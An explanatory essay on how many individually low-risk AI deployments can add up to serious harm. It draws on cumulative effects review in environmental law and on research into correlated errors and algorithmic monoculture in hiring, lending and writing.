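# Governing AI deployments whose risks are small one by one and large together

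## How risks that are small one at a time escape review

Regulators mostly decide case by case whether a proposed mine, road or AI system is risky enough to deserve a closer look. Under threshold review, officials examine only the projects or systems that exceed a set size or level of risk or fall into a set category, and the rest go ahead with few conditions or none. This focuses limited attention where a single mistake would do the most harm. But many proposals can each fall below the threshold and still do serious harm together. Environmental specialists call the combined result a cumulative effect, meaning the effect of an action together with other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever takes them.

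AI laws also rely on thresholds, and organisations now use AI for many small jobs that no regulator would think worth reviewing individually. Environmental agencies faced the problem of small risks adding up half a century earlier, and their record is long enough to learn from, including its failures.

### Why regulators use thresholds

The plainest reason is that thorough reviews are expensive and slow, and no agency has the staff to do one for every project as small as a fence or footpath. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), enacted in 1970, requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of projects they carry out, fund or permit. Its most thorough form of review is the environmental impact statement. According to *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), a report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, a task force estimated in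 2003 that a typical statement cost between $250,000 and $2 million. Agencies now have two years to finish one, or three if the case is extraordinarily complex, as Zapatka and Landau (2026) explain in *NEPA by the Numbers*.

Small operators complain that heavy procedures are hardest on those with the least to spend. The Yukon Environmental and Socio-economic Assessment Board, which assesses projects in a territory of north-western Canada, considered this complaint when it drew up guidelines on cumulative effects. Practitioners had often objected that existing methods put small projects through the same comprehensive assessment as large ones, and the board tried to write guidelines it could scale to each project.

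Too much review can also obscure what matters. Before issuing its *National Environmental Policy Act—Regulations* (1978), the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, held public hearings on how the act was working. Many witnesses complained that impact statements were so long and detailed that it was hard to tell important issues from trivial ones. Agreement was so broad that an oil industry spokesman adopted all the testimony of the president of the Sierra Club, an environmental group.

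Agencies therefore begin with screening, which decides whether a project needs an assessment. In the United States, an official first checks the project against a list of categories that the agency has judged normally harmless. The list at the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, includes snow fences and nesting platforms for wild birds. If the project fits a category and the official finds no extraordinary circumstances, the official applies a "categorical exclusion" and the review ends. A project that fits no category and has uncertain effects gets an environmental assessment, a shorter study that leads either to a finding of no significant impact or to a full environmental impact statement. If the effects are plainly significant, the agency goes straight to the full statement.

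Few proposals go through a full statement. GAO reports the Council's estimate that about 95 per cent of reviews are exclusions and fewer than 1 per cent are full statements. The proportions vary by agency. Fleischman, Struthers and colleagues found that 82.3 per cent of 33,976 US Forest Service decisions from 2005 to 2018 fitted exclusions and 1.9 per cent went through a full statement. Zapatka and Landau counted 91 per cent of roughly 32,000 energy-related reviews as exclusions.

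These percentages count reviews and do not measure harm. A threshold that excludes nine proposals in ten may let through nine-tenths of the damage or almost none of it. Defenders of thresholds can fairly read the figures as a sign that the filter works, since solar projects with a larger generating capacity were more likely to receive close scrutiny in Zapatka and Landau's data. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster permitting, goes further. It argues that review should concentrate on large, disruptive infrastructure, and that agencies should clear actions without significant impact as fast as possible or not review them at all. There is little to say against this if the excluded actions are harmless, both singly and together, but the number of exclusions can't show whether they are.

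### What can build up below the line

Suppose a law requires review of any project that clears more than 50 hectares of forest, and two hundred projects clear two hectares each. Together they clear 400 hectares, eight times the threshold, but none is reviewed. No official has made a mistake, because each project was correctly judged too small to require review.

Lowering the threshold would not be enough to fix this, because officials could assess all two hundred projects one by one and still not assess their combined effects. The Yukon planning document *Cumulative Effects Management* acknowledges that judging cumulative effects requires knowledge beyond the scope of any one project. Several bodies also share the work of regulating the pressures on the land and monitoring its condition. In March 2026 the territory's government was still developing a Yukon-wide framework.

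Noble (2010), in *Cumulative Environmental Effects and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, described how small projects built up in an area of about 1,940 square kilometres in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan. The area had native prairie, active sand dunes and many rare or endangered features. It also held some 1,500 natural gas wells and more than 3,000 kilometres of roads and trails. Only five proposals for wells had gone through a full environmental assessment. All five assessments concluded that the impacts were not significant, and none discussed cumulative effects. Noble says cumulative effects are "screened out" because officials judge each development apart from everything else on the landscape, find significant harm unlikely, and so never reach the stage at which anyone would add the developments up. His figures show how dense the development had become and how little of it had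 been fully assessed, but not how much prairie or wildlife was lost as a result.

### The tyranny of small decisions

The economist Alfred Kahn, of Cornell University, gave the general problem its best-known name in "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" (1966), which used the loss of a railway as its example. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells the story. In the 1950s a slow, uncomfortable passenger line served Ithaca, New York, where Cornell is. It was the only way to get there in all weathers. In good weather people went by car, bus or plane instead, so the line lost money, and the railway closed it in May 1959. Travellers were dismayed. Each had only decided how to travel on a particular day, and none had chosen to be without a train.

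Kahn supposes that a hundred consumers each choose option *x*, and that the market responds with a large decision *X*, equal to 100*x*. The same hundred people would not necessarily have voted for *X* if asked. In the railway's case, the travellers' choices were sensible, and so was the railway's decision given those choices. Yet nobody preferred the outcome, because each traveller decided only about a single journey and only the railway decided about the line. Kahn says only that the sum *may* differ from what people want. Often a hundred small choices add up to something that everybody is content with.

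William Odum, an environmental scientist at the University of Virginia, applied the argument to the environment. In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, Odum (1982) wrote that Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland between 1950 and 1970. Owners and local authorities converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time, and no one planned or debated the large-scale conversion that resulted. The Florida Everglades declined in the same way, as people added drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami one by one. Odum thought that the public would probably have voted to keep the marshes. This is a guess, since he cites no survey, but his argument doesn't depend on it. His main complaint is that higher levels of government are supposed to set the limits for smaller decisions, and that here the central question never reached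 them.

The two cases differ in a way that matters for regulation. Kahn's travellers lost something that they themselves used. A person who fills in two hectares of marsh gets all the benefit and bears only a small part of the loss, so he has no reason to stop even if he foresees exactly how much marsh will be lost in total.

### The 1978 definition and what became of it

American officials had seen the problem before Odum wrote about it. In interim guidelines of 1970, they warned that the effects of many federal decisions could be "individually limited but cumulatively considerable", a phrase quoted in *Introduction to Cumulative Effects Analysis*, a later handbook from the Council on Environmental Quality. In 1978 the Council turned the warning into a binding definition of cumulative impact: the impact on the environment that results from adding an action's incremental impact to other past,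 present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, regardless of which agency or person undertakes them. The Council added that such impacts can result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time".

The definition covers past and future actions, including other people's, so an agency approving one well has to consider wells that others drilled. The Council included two further safeguards in the same regulations, which on paper closed the gap in threshold review. An agency could exclude a category of actions from review only if those actions had no significant effect "individually or cumulatively", and nobody could avoid a finding of significance by breaking a project into small parts.

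In practice, by the 1990s agencies were preparing about 45,000 of the shorter environmental assessments in a typical year, compared with 450 full statements, according to *Introduction to Cumulative Effects Analysis*. The handbook cites a study of 89 such assessments from the first half of 1992, of which only 35 mentioned cumulative effects. Nearly half of those 35 gave no evidence for their conclusions. The sample is small and old, but it covers the level of review at which most of the studied projects stopped.

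The definition is no longer in force in the United States, where it was written. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the official collection of US rules, records its repeal under a 2020 revision. The Council on Environmental Quality restored parts of the older rules in 2022, then withdrew all of its regulations under the act, provisionally in February 2025 and finally in January 2026. In *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the Council argued that it had no authority to bind other agencies once a 1977 presidential order was revoked. In February 2026 the Department of the Interior dropped its own requirement to analyse cumulative impacts, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law reported in *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026).

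The rule is no longer in force, but the idea behind it is still used. YESAB (2020) uses wording similar to that of 1978, and practitioners in Europe, Australia and New Zealand work with similar methods, according to *Cumulative Effects Assessment and Management*, a guide from the International Association for Impact Assessment. The method, known as cumulative effects assessment, starts from a valued component, which is the thing to be protected, such as a river or a species. The assessor works out how the proposed project would affect it, lists the other actions that affect it, and sets a baseline against which to measure change. The assessor can then estimate the combined effect, judge whether it is significant and, if it is, look for ways to reduce it. Nelson (2025), in *Introducing Cumulative Environmental Impacts as a Central Problem for Law*, also starts with what people care about,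 and only then asks which actions threaten it, whatever their size. She adds that recognising that small actions matter does not necessarily mean limiting them or blaming the people who take them.

### From gas wells to AI deployments

An AI deployment is one AI system put to one use by one organisation. A dental practice's chatbot that answers questions about appointments is one deployment, and a shop's AI software that writes product descriptions is another. Neither business is likely to have built its AI, and both products may run on the same base model, a general-purpose AI model that one company trains and many others build on. A supplier adds instructions, some data and perhaps a little further training, then sells the result to dentists or shops. Thousands of deployments can rest on one base model, though the customers have never heard of one another and may not know which model they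 are using.

Two gas wells on the same prairie add to each other's effects because they share a landscape. Two AI deployments can similarly affect the same people. They can also share the model that makes their decisions, along with any faults in it, and gas wells have no close equivalent to that.

AI laws that use thresholds often set them as risk tiers. The law sorts AI systems into tiers, usually by their purpose, and imposes heavier duties on those in higher tiers. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, has a tier for "high-risk" systems. Assigning a system to a tier is much like screening a project, and officials or companies do it one system at a time.

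To see how small risks might accumulate, imagine a region with 400 letting agencies, the firms that find tenants for landlords. Each agency uses a small AI tool that reads the enquiries about a home it has advertised and ranks them. A member of staff then phones people, starting from the top of the list. Several suppliers sell these tools under different names, but every tool is built on one of three base models. No agency handles more than a small part of the region's lettings, and none knows how its competitors' tools rank the same people. The valued component is fair access to housing for everyone in the region looking for a home to rent.

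A regulator could inspect any one of these agencies and find only a minor office aid. The 400 together may amount to something more, depending on the tools and the people they rank, but the law may not oblige anyone to find out. The remaining questions are whether the rules now being written for AI repeat the failure of project-by-project environmental review, and what has worked against that failure in the fifty years since regulators first described it.

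## Working out whether and how small risks add up

Whether the 400 letting tools do serious harm together depends on how their effects combine. If each tool causes a small delay, a regulator can measure the total harm by adding up the delays. But if the tools all turn away the same people, those people may have nowhere to rent, and a regulator who only totals the errors will miss this.

Researchers have never agreed on one way to sort cumulative effects. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997) lists eight types, including "time crowding", where disturbances come too often for a place to recover between them, and "space crowding", where too many fall close together. The handbook also sorts effects more simply, by whether they come from one action or several and whether they add or interact. A list for AI needs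 at least one more type, for failures that come from a shared model.

### Simple addition

The simplest case is a sum. If N sources have effects e₁ to e_N on the same valued component, the total is

E = e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N.

When a law requires review only for sources above a threshold t, the total from N unreviewed sources can approach N × t. In the forest example, where the threshold was 50 hectares, the two hundred projects could have cleared 49 hectares each without review, or 9,800 in total. Halving the threshold would halve the maximum unreviewed total, but doubling the number of projects would bring it back to its original level.

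Suppose each of the 400 letting agencies hears from 250 suitable applicants a year, and its tool wrongly rejects 20% of them by ranking them so low that nobody phones them. Each agency then makes 50 such errors a year, and the region's total is 20,000. On average, the total is the same whether the tools' errors are independent or correlated. A regulator can tell whether harms simply add up by checking whether each new source adds about as much harm as the last, however many there already are.

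Estimates of a combined risk can depend on whether one adds doses or effects. In *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish*, Brian, Harris and colleagues (2005) exposed male minnows to five oestrogenic chemicals, which are female hormones or substances that act like them, and measured a yolk protein that normally only females make. For each chemical, the team found the concentration that gave half the maximum response. At one-fifth of that concentration, no chemical had a significant effect alone. Together, the five amounted to one full dose, which should give half the maximum response, and the fish responded as predicted. Adding the five separate effects would have predicted almost no response, because each was close to zero. Adding the doses worked because the chemicals act on the body in a similar way.

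### The chance of at least one serious failure

Some harms are too serious to happen even once. If each of N independent deployments has a probability p of failing in a year, the chance that none fails is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of 20,000 deployments has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year, and failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails that year is about 86%. On average, two fail each year. Yet an inspector who looks at only one deployment sees a system expected to fail about once in 10,000 years.

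When the probabilities differ, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply it to queries put to a single language model and call the result aggregate risk. They point out that developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If one query in 10,000 produces a dangerous answer, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of producing none.

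The result depends heavily on p, which is hard to estimate for rare events. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI, gives an example from nuclear power. Insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report at the time estimated once in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. If 400 reactors run for a year, the chance of at least one serious incident is 63% by the insurers' estimate and 2% by the government's.

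This type applies only where the harm comes as rare, separate events, any one of which would be serious. At least one of 20,000 chatbots will almost certainly give somebody a wrong appointment time, for example, but one such mistake hardly matters.

### Correlated failure

The 86% figure assumes that deployments fail independently. If all 20,000 run on one model and always fail together, the chance of any failure in a year drops to 1 in 10,000, but then all 20,000 fail at once. The average is still two failures a year. The difference matters to insurers. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle a single loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*.

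An insurer can pay for one customer's large loss because most other customers have none at the time. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that a fault in a shared base model removes that protection because it can reach every user at once. A hurricane also hits many customers together, but insurers can see what caused the losses and measure the storm's strength, whereas a faulty model has no outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity.

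Deployments can share more than a model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that three companies supply about 80% of the market for base models and three supply roughly 60% of cloud computing, and adds that a single court ruling can raise everyone's liability at once. It also says that correlated failure is limited because model providers run several families of models with different weaknesses and most developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps with an outage, which everybody notices, but does little when a model misjudges certain people without anyone noticing, because nobody knows to switch.

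If a suitable tenant applies to ten agencies, and each agency's tool wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants, the chance that all ten reject her depends on how the tools' errors are related.

| Relation between the ten tools | Chance that all ten reject a suitable applicant | People per 100,000 suitable applicants | Error rate in an audit of one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| All err independently | 0.2¹⁰, about 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 20% |
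| The ten cover all three base models; tools on one model always agree, and the models err independently | 0.2³ = 0.8% | 800 | 20% |
| All use one base model and always agree | 20% | 20,000 | 20% |

If 100,000 suitable applicants try ten agencies each, the tools wrongly reject about 200,000 applications in every row. In the first row, nearly everyone is wrongly rejected a few times, two on average. In the last row, 20,000 people are rejected by all ten agencies and the other 80,000 by none. An auditor who tests one tool can't tell these situations apart.

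Real tools probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose all ten act as one tool on a random 10% of applicants and err independently on the rest. The chance that all ten reject a suitable applicant is then about 2%, or 2,000 people per 100,000. Even this weak correlation between the tools accounts for nearly all of those cases.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, offer a way to detect the pattern. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share that chance alone would produce:

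H = (observed share whom all k systems fail) ÷ (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k),

where f₁ to f_k are the separate failure rates. A value of 1 is what independent errors would give, and a higher value means that failures fall on the same people more often than that. For two letting tools that each reject 20%, chance gives 4%. If the two always agree, the observed share is 20% and H is 5. With ten such tools H is nearly 2 million, so it makes sense to compare values only for the same number of systems and similar failure rates.

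A high H can have causes other than a shared model. For example, quite different tools might all misjudge a self-employed applicant with an irregular income. Sharing a model also doesn't guarantee a high H. In experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, the result depended on how developers had adapted the model.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, raise a more basic objection, which they make about hiring. Calculations like the one in the table assume that each tool has a pass mark and that everyone above it gets a place. But if 1,000 people want 900 homes, 100 go without, whether the agencies use one model or thirty. Even when agencies share a model, rejection by one doesn't mean rejection by all, since the runner-up for one home may come first for the next. Using different models doesn't guarantee anyone a place either, since someone whom every tool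 ranks second can still miss out if each tool ranks a different person first.

Sharing one tool instead of using a mixture can make it more or less likely that a whole group is shut out. If every available tool ranks some group at the bottom, a shared tool is certain to shut out a whole group, while a mixture may let some of its members through. If no tool is that biased, a shared tool can't shut out a whole group, but a mixture still could by chance. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove in one shared tool than in many.

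The letting figures count people whom every tool wrongly rejects, not people left without a home. But a shared error that persists can put the same people at the bottom of the list month after month, whereas independent errors would be spread across more people. Many decisions also involve no fixed number of places. Giving one person a bank account doesn't prevent another from getting one, so if ten banks run the same faulty identity check, the people it wrongly rejects go without an account.

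### How correlation affects the variance of a total

Correlation leaves the average total alone but makes the actual total much less predictable. The usual measure of spread is the variance, written σ², which is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, gives a typical distance from the mean. Let ρ be the average correlation between pairs of sources, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move in step. When N sources each have variance σ², the variance of their total is

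Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ².

The variance of the total across N deployments has two parts. The sum of the individual variances grows in proportion to N, and the sum of the covariances grows roughly in proportion to N². Suppose 400 letting agencies each make an average of 50 wrongful rejections a year, with a standard deviation of 10. The total averages 20,000 whatever the correlation ρ between agencies, but its standard deviation is 200 if ρ is 0, about 1,280 if ρ is 0.1, and 4,000 if ρ is 1.

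Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average agency's result, in the form that Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use for AI traders in a market:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second does not change. Ross and colleagues call the second term a floor. Among the language models they tested, it was about half the variance of a single model. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive a similar floor for the worst losses of a group of AI systems that share a model, however large the group becomes. Their result is mathematical, and the numbers they use in it are only illustrative.

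### Interaction between systems

Two systems can also have an effect together that neither has alone. If E(A) and E(B) are their separate effects and E(A,B) is their joint effect, the interaction is

I = E(A,B) − E(A) − E(B).

The Council's handbook calls effects synergistic when their joint harm is greater than the sum of their separate harms, and countervailing when it is smaller. In its example of a synergistic effect, nutrients and heated water enter the same river and cause an algal bloom, which removes more oxygen than the two would separately.

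Pricing software at German petrol stations is a case where the combined effect has been measured. The software, which sets prices automatically, became widely available to stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had no record of which stations bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. In markets with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. In an earlier working paper by Assad, margins in two-station markets did not change when one station adopted it and rose 28% when both did. The separate effects add up to zero, so the whole 28% comes from the interaction. A regulator who studied only stations whose rival had no such software would have found it harmless.

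When systems keep responding to one another, no simple sum gives the total, because each system's behaviour depends on the result. Nagaraj and Lee describe the harm in such a case as a fixed point, a level that reproduces itself. Suppose that each letting tool would wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants by itself, but also marks people down if other agencies have rejected them. If this adds half of the average rejection rate r elsewhere, then

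r = 0.10 + 0.5r,

which gives r = 20%. Half of the errors come from the tool and half from the company it keeps. A laboratory test of the tool would show 10%. This gap between a system's results alone and its results among others is the sign of interaction.

### Tipping points

Sometimes harm stays small until the total pressure S reaches a critical level S*, and then jumps. Suppose a housing ombudsman can settle 100 complaints a week. If the 400 agencies together cause 96 a week, the ombudsman keeps up. If they cause 104, the backlog grows by four a week and passes 200 within a year. The difference between 96 and 104 a week is about one complaint per agency per year, which no agency would notice.

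Failures that spread from system to system have a similar threshold. Suppose each failure causes R others on average. If R is below 1, a single failure leads to a total of about 1/(1 − R) failures on average, including the first, which is two if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, a single failure can spread through much of the network. Nagaraj and Lee find a threshold of this kind for AI systems that depend on one another.

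In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) applies the idea to whole societies. She argues that many smaller disruptions caused by AI could weaken institutions and markets until a modest shock brings an irreversible collapse. Her argument is conceptual, and she does not measure how near such a collapse might be.

Tipping points are hard to recognise in advance, because data from below the critical level look reassuring. A regulator needs to know how much the valued component can withstand. Nelson (2025) notes in *Why Cumulative Environmental Problems Are Difficult and Implications for Law* that taking an amount of water that hardly affects a large river could be catastrophic if the source were a small stream in a dry region. Recovery that takes longer after each disturbance, or a backlog that no longer clears, suggests that little capacity is left.

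### Repeated effects on the same person

Correlated failure explains why the same person may be unlucky many times. The combined harm to her may also be greater than the sum of the individual harms. A rental applicant loses an evening if one agency ignores her, but if ten agencies ignore her over ten weeks, her old lease may end before she has found a new home.

According to the Council's handbook, effects accumulate when a second disturbance arrives before recovery from the first is complete. If each exposure adds an amount d, and a share r of the existing burden remains when the next exposure arrives, the burden after k exposures is

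d(1 + r + r² + … + r^(k−1)).

If each exposure adds an effect d, and a fraction r of the burden remains when the next exposure arrives, the burden levels off at d/(1 − r) for r below 1. If half remains each time, the burden never exceeds twice the effect of one exposure. If 90% remains, it climbs towards ten times that effect, and if nobody recovers, it grows without limit. More deployments shorten the gaps between exposures and so raise r, even if no single deployment has changed.

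In *The silent accumulation*, Šucha (2026) proposes describing a person's exposure to AI by its frequency, its duration, how strongly each system shapes what the person thinks or does, the variety of systems, and the stage of life at which the person meets them. He suspects that many low-risk systems together may wear down attention and independent judgement, but he labels the cumulative claims speculative and says what would count against them. For attention, it would count against the claim if long-term studies showed only differences that people had beforehand, or if the changes were fully reversible. Full reversibility would mean an r close to zero for anyone who gets a long enough break.

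This type can be recognized by harm that depends on how many systems each person encounters and how close together those encounters are. Agencies' records of their own decisions will not show this unless someone can link each person's records across agencies.

### When small risks do not add up

Some harms saturate, meaning they reach a limit. Once one company has leaked a person's phone number, a second leak of the same number reveals little new information. Saturation is not very reassuring, since the damage levels off only because most of it has already happened.

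Recovery can keep pace with new harm when r is small. Fast repair can likewise keep pace with new technical faults. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that hidden faults have less time to build up in AI because developers replace large parts of the technology every few months.

Independent errors in opposite directions can cancel. If some tools overestimate rents and others underestimate them, the average estimate across 400 agencies may be very accurate. That is useful to anyone who relies on the average, but some tenants will still have paid too much.

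Correlation between AI systems can be helpful or harmful, depending on whether the information they share is sound. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that prices stayed closer to an asset's true value as AI traders with sound information replaced traders who acted at random. But when every AI trader read the same false commentary, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as they did with random traders alone.

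Benefits may also outweigh the harm. Suppose that letting agency staff wrongly rejected 25% of suitable applicants and that the AI tools replacing them wrongly reject 20%. If each of 400 agencies sees 250 suitable applicants a year, there are 5,000 fewer wrongful rejections a year. But now consider suitable applicants who each try ten agencies. If the staff erred independently, all ten agencies would have rejected only about one such applicant in a million. If the tools all share one model and so reject the same people, all ten reject one in five. There are fewer wrongful rejections in total, but far more people are rejected everywhere they apply, so a regulator has to decide which of the two matters before offsetting one against the other.

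### Assigning a case to a type

A case can belong to several types at once, so it is worth working through all of these steps.

1. **Choose the valued component and a unit of harm.** For letting, the unit might be wrongful rejections, or people whom every agency rejects. Find out the present condition of the component and how much more it can take. Without this, a total has no clear meaning.
2. **Ask whether one failure would be serious by itself.** If so, calculate the chance of at least one. This takes a count of deployments and a failure rate from incident records or large tests, with a high and a low estimate.
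3. **Check whether the systems fail on the same cases.** Put identical test applications through all the tools and compare the joint failures with the product of the separate rates. If nobody can run such a test, calculate the result for fully independent and fully shared errors. The gap shows how much depends on the missing data.
4. **Check whether a system has different effects when others are present.** The best evidence comes from comparing similar places where none, some or all of the organisations use AI, as in the petrol study.
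5. **Find out how often the same person is affected.** This requires records that follow people across organisations, with dates, and some measure of how far they recover in between.
6. **See how harm changes as deployments increase.** Measure it at several levels of use. A constant increase per deployment points to simple addition, and a shrinking one to saturation or recovery. An increase that grows suggests interaction or an approaching tipping point, and in that case measurements from a period of low use are a poor guide to what comes next.

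## Checking the evidence that AI deployments accumulate harm

The 400 letting agencies and their error rates are imaginary. In real AI systems, researchers have measured some of the effects this example illustrates. For other effects, the evidence is still an argument, a simulation or a comparison with another technology. The two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse because many papers contain both.

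### Shared errors

Concern about shared errors began with a mathematical model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan imagined firms competing for the same job candidates. Each firm can rank candidates using its own recruiters or an algorithm that is also available to its rivals. Even if the algorithm is more accurate than any firm's recruiters, the firms may hire weaker candidates overall once they all adopt it. After the first firm has chosen, the second takes the runner-up from the same list, which contains the same mistakes. The second firm's own recruiters might have spotted a strong candidate whom the list ranked too low. As with Kahn's railway, sensible individual decisions can add up to a bad result. Kleinberg and Raghavan called reliance on a single algorithm "monoculture", a term from farming.

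*Picking on the Same Person*, the 2022 paper that introduced the ratio H, focused on the people the firms reject rather than on the firms. In 2023 Toups, Bommasani and colleagues looked for such people in the results of commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. Across 11 datasets, they found users whom every available system misclassified. When a system improved, the improvement mostly helped users whom some other system already classified correctly.

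Those systems came before the wide use of language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models to see whether those from different companies make different mistakes. They took two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions and, for each pair of models, looked only at questions that both had got wrong. In a collection from Stanford University, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question there has three wrong answers, so choosing among them at random would produce agreement a third of the time. In a collection from the AI platform Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong answers, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

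Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. Accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Progress may therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones more alike.

As with a high value of H, agreement above chance doesn't prove that the models share a fault, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The cause of the agreement matters little to a person whom both models misjudge, but it matters to a regulator choosing a remedy, because requiring firms to use different models would do little about cases so misleading that every model gets them wrong.

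*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran into the same difficulty. It compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of AI for grading work against set criteria. The two kinds tended to err on the same items, and language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible causes included overlapping training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human graders whose marks counted as correct, but the data could not distinguish between these causes.

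Kim and colleagues studied how shared errors might affect job applicants by having 20 language models score 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated employers who advertise the same job and each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all 20 used the same model, 75% would get none, because every employer would invite the same quarter.

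Some of this exclusion may be justified, because perfectly accurate judges would also all reject the same unsuitable applicants. The 20% includes both shared error and correct agreement, and the simulation doesn't show how much of it is error.

The result also changes when employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill, as Hedden and Raghavan's objection would suggest. In another simulation, 30 employers with one vacancy each went down their ranked lists of applicants until they hired someone. When all employers used one model, the people who found work got jobs nearer the top of their own wish lists, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. But applying to more employers helped less. Applying to 30 employers instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to find a job when rankings were random, but only about twice as likely when all employers shared a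 model. This smaller advantage is fairer to people who have no time for many applications, but worse for anyone the model misjudges.

The burden may not fall evenly either. According to *Monocultural Biases* (2026), language models share biases that lead to unequal rates of exclusion from hiring. Human employers are biased too, but in a large experiment the paper cites, which used made-up applications, discrimination against Black applicants varied greatly between employers, so an applicant whom one employer treated unfairly had a reasonable chance of fairer treatment elsewhere.

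### Rejection by real hiring software

Measuring how often different employers reject the same people in practice requires tracking real applicants across employers, which simulations can't do. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) did this in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for large employers. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

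Applicants play short online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random players. On average, the models recommended 58% of applicants, and the rest were unlikely to reach a human reviewer.

Of the people who applied to ten positions, the pymetrics software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce. This was partly because pymetrics used 42 of its models at more than one employer, so a model that recommended rejecting an applicant at one employer did the same at the others. But the pattern also appeared across different models, which drew on many of the same games. Pymetrics also reused an applicant's game results for 330 days.

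Bommasani and colleagues then ran every applicant through every model, and at least one model recommended each applicant. To bring the share of people rejected everywhere they applied below 0.1%, each applicant would have needed to send 25 applications, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently. For comparison, the team reanalysed an experiment in which researchers had sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, the share rejected everywhere was very close to what independent decisions would produce.

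This is the best field evidence that deployments by separate organisations can fail the same people. But most applicants applied only once, so the 4% figure applies to a small and perhaps unusual group. The study did not test whether the games predict performance at work, so it doesn't show how many of those people would have been good employees. The systems it studied were not language models. An applicant whom pymetrics rejected ten times could also still find work with an employer that didn't use it.

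The same records show that totals can also hide harm. American guidelines treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as a possible sign of discrimination. Across all applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.9, which passes this test. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, about 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and these positions received a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. A regulator therefore needs to check both the overall rates and the rates for each position.

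### Narrower ideas and similar advice

A shared model can also make people's work more alike. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some of them with ideas from an AI model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, especially those by less creative writers. But these stories resembled one another more than the unaided ones did. In 2025 Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues gave writing tasks to 118 people in India and the United States, and found that AI suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

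Switching to another model may not restore the variety. According to Kim and colleagues, Wenger and Kenett (2025) found that different language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than different people's do. Wu and colleagues (2024) found that one model's code varied less than the code it had learned from, and that adjusting the model's settings for more varied output did not solve the problem.

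Experts starting to make the same judgement calls would be a more serious loss than stories becoming similar. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of what causes what, to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. Four points in the analysis each had two defensible options. A coin toss decided which one the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. Participants followed the agent 86% of the time. When explaining their choices afterwards, 77% repeated its arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

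The coin toss kept the agents from all pushing the same way. Ordinary AI products don't randomise their views like this, so if a product's base model favours one option, most of its users may end up with that option. The trial did not measure whether this happens, and its agents had instructions to argue a side, which everyday tools may do less firmly. When a coin toss set the agent's view on the final recommendation itself, the effect was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance.

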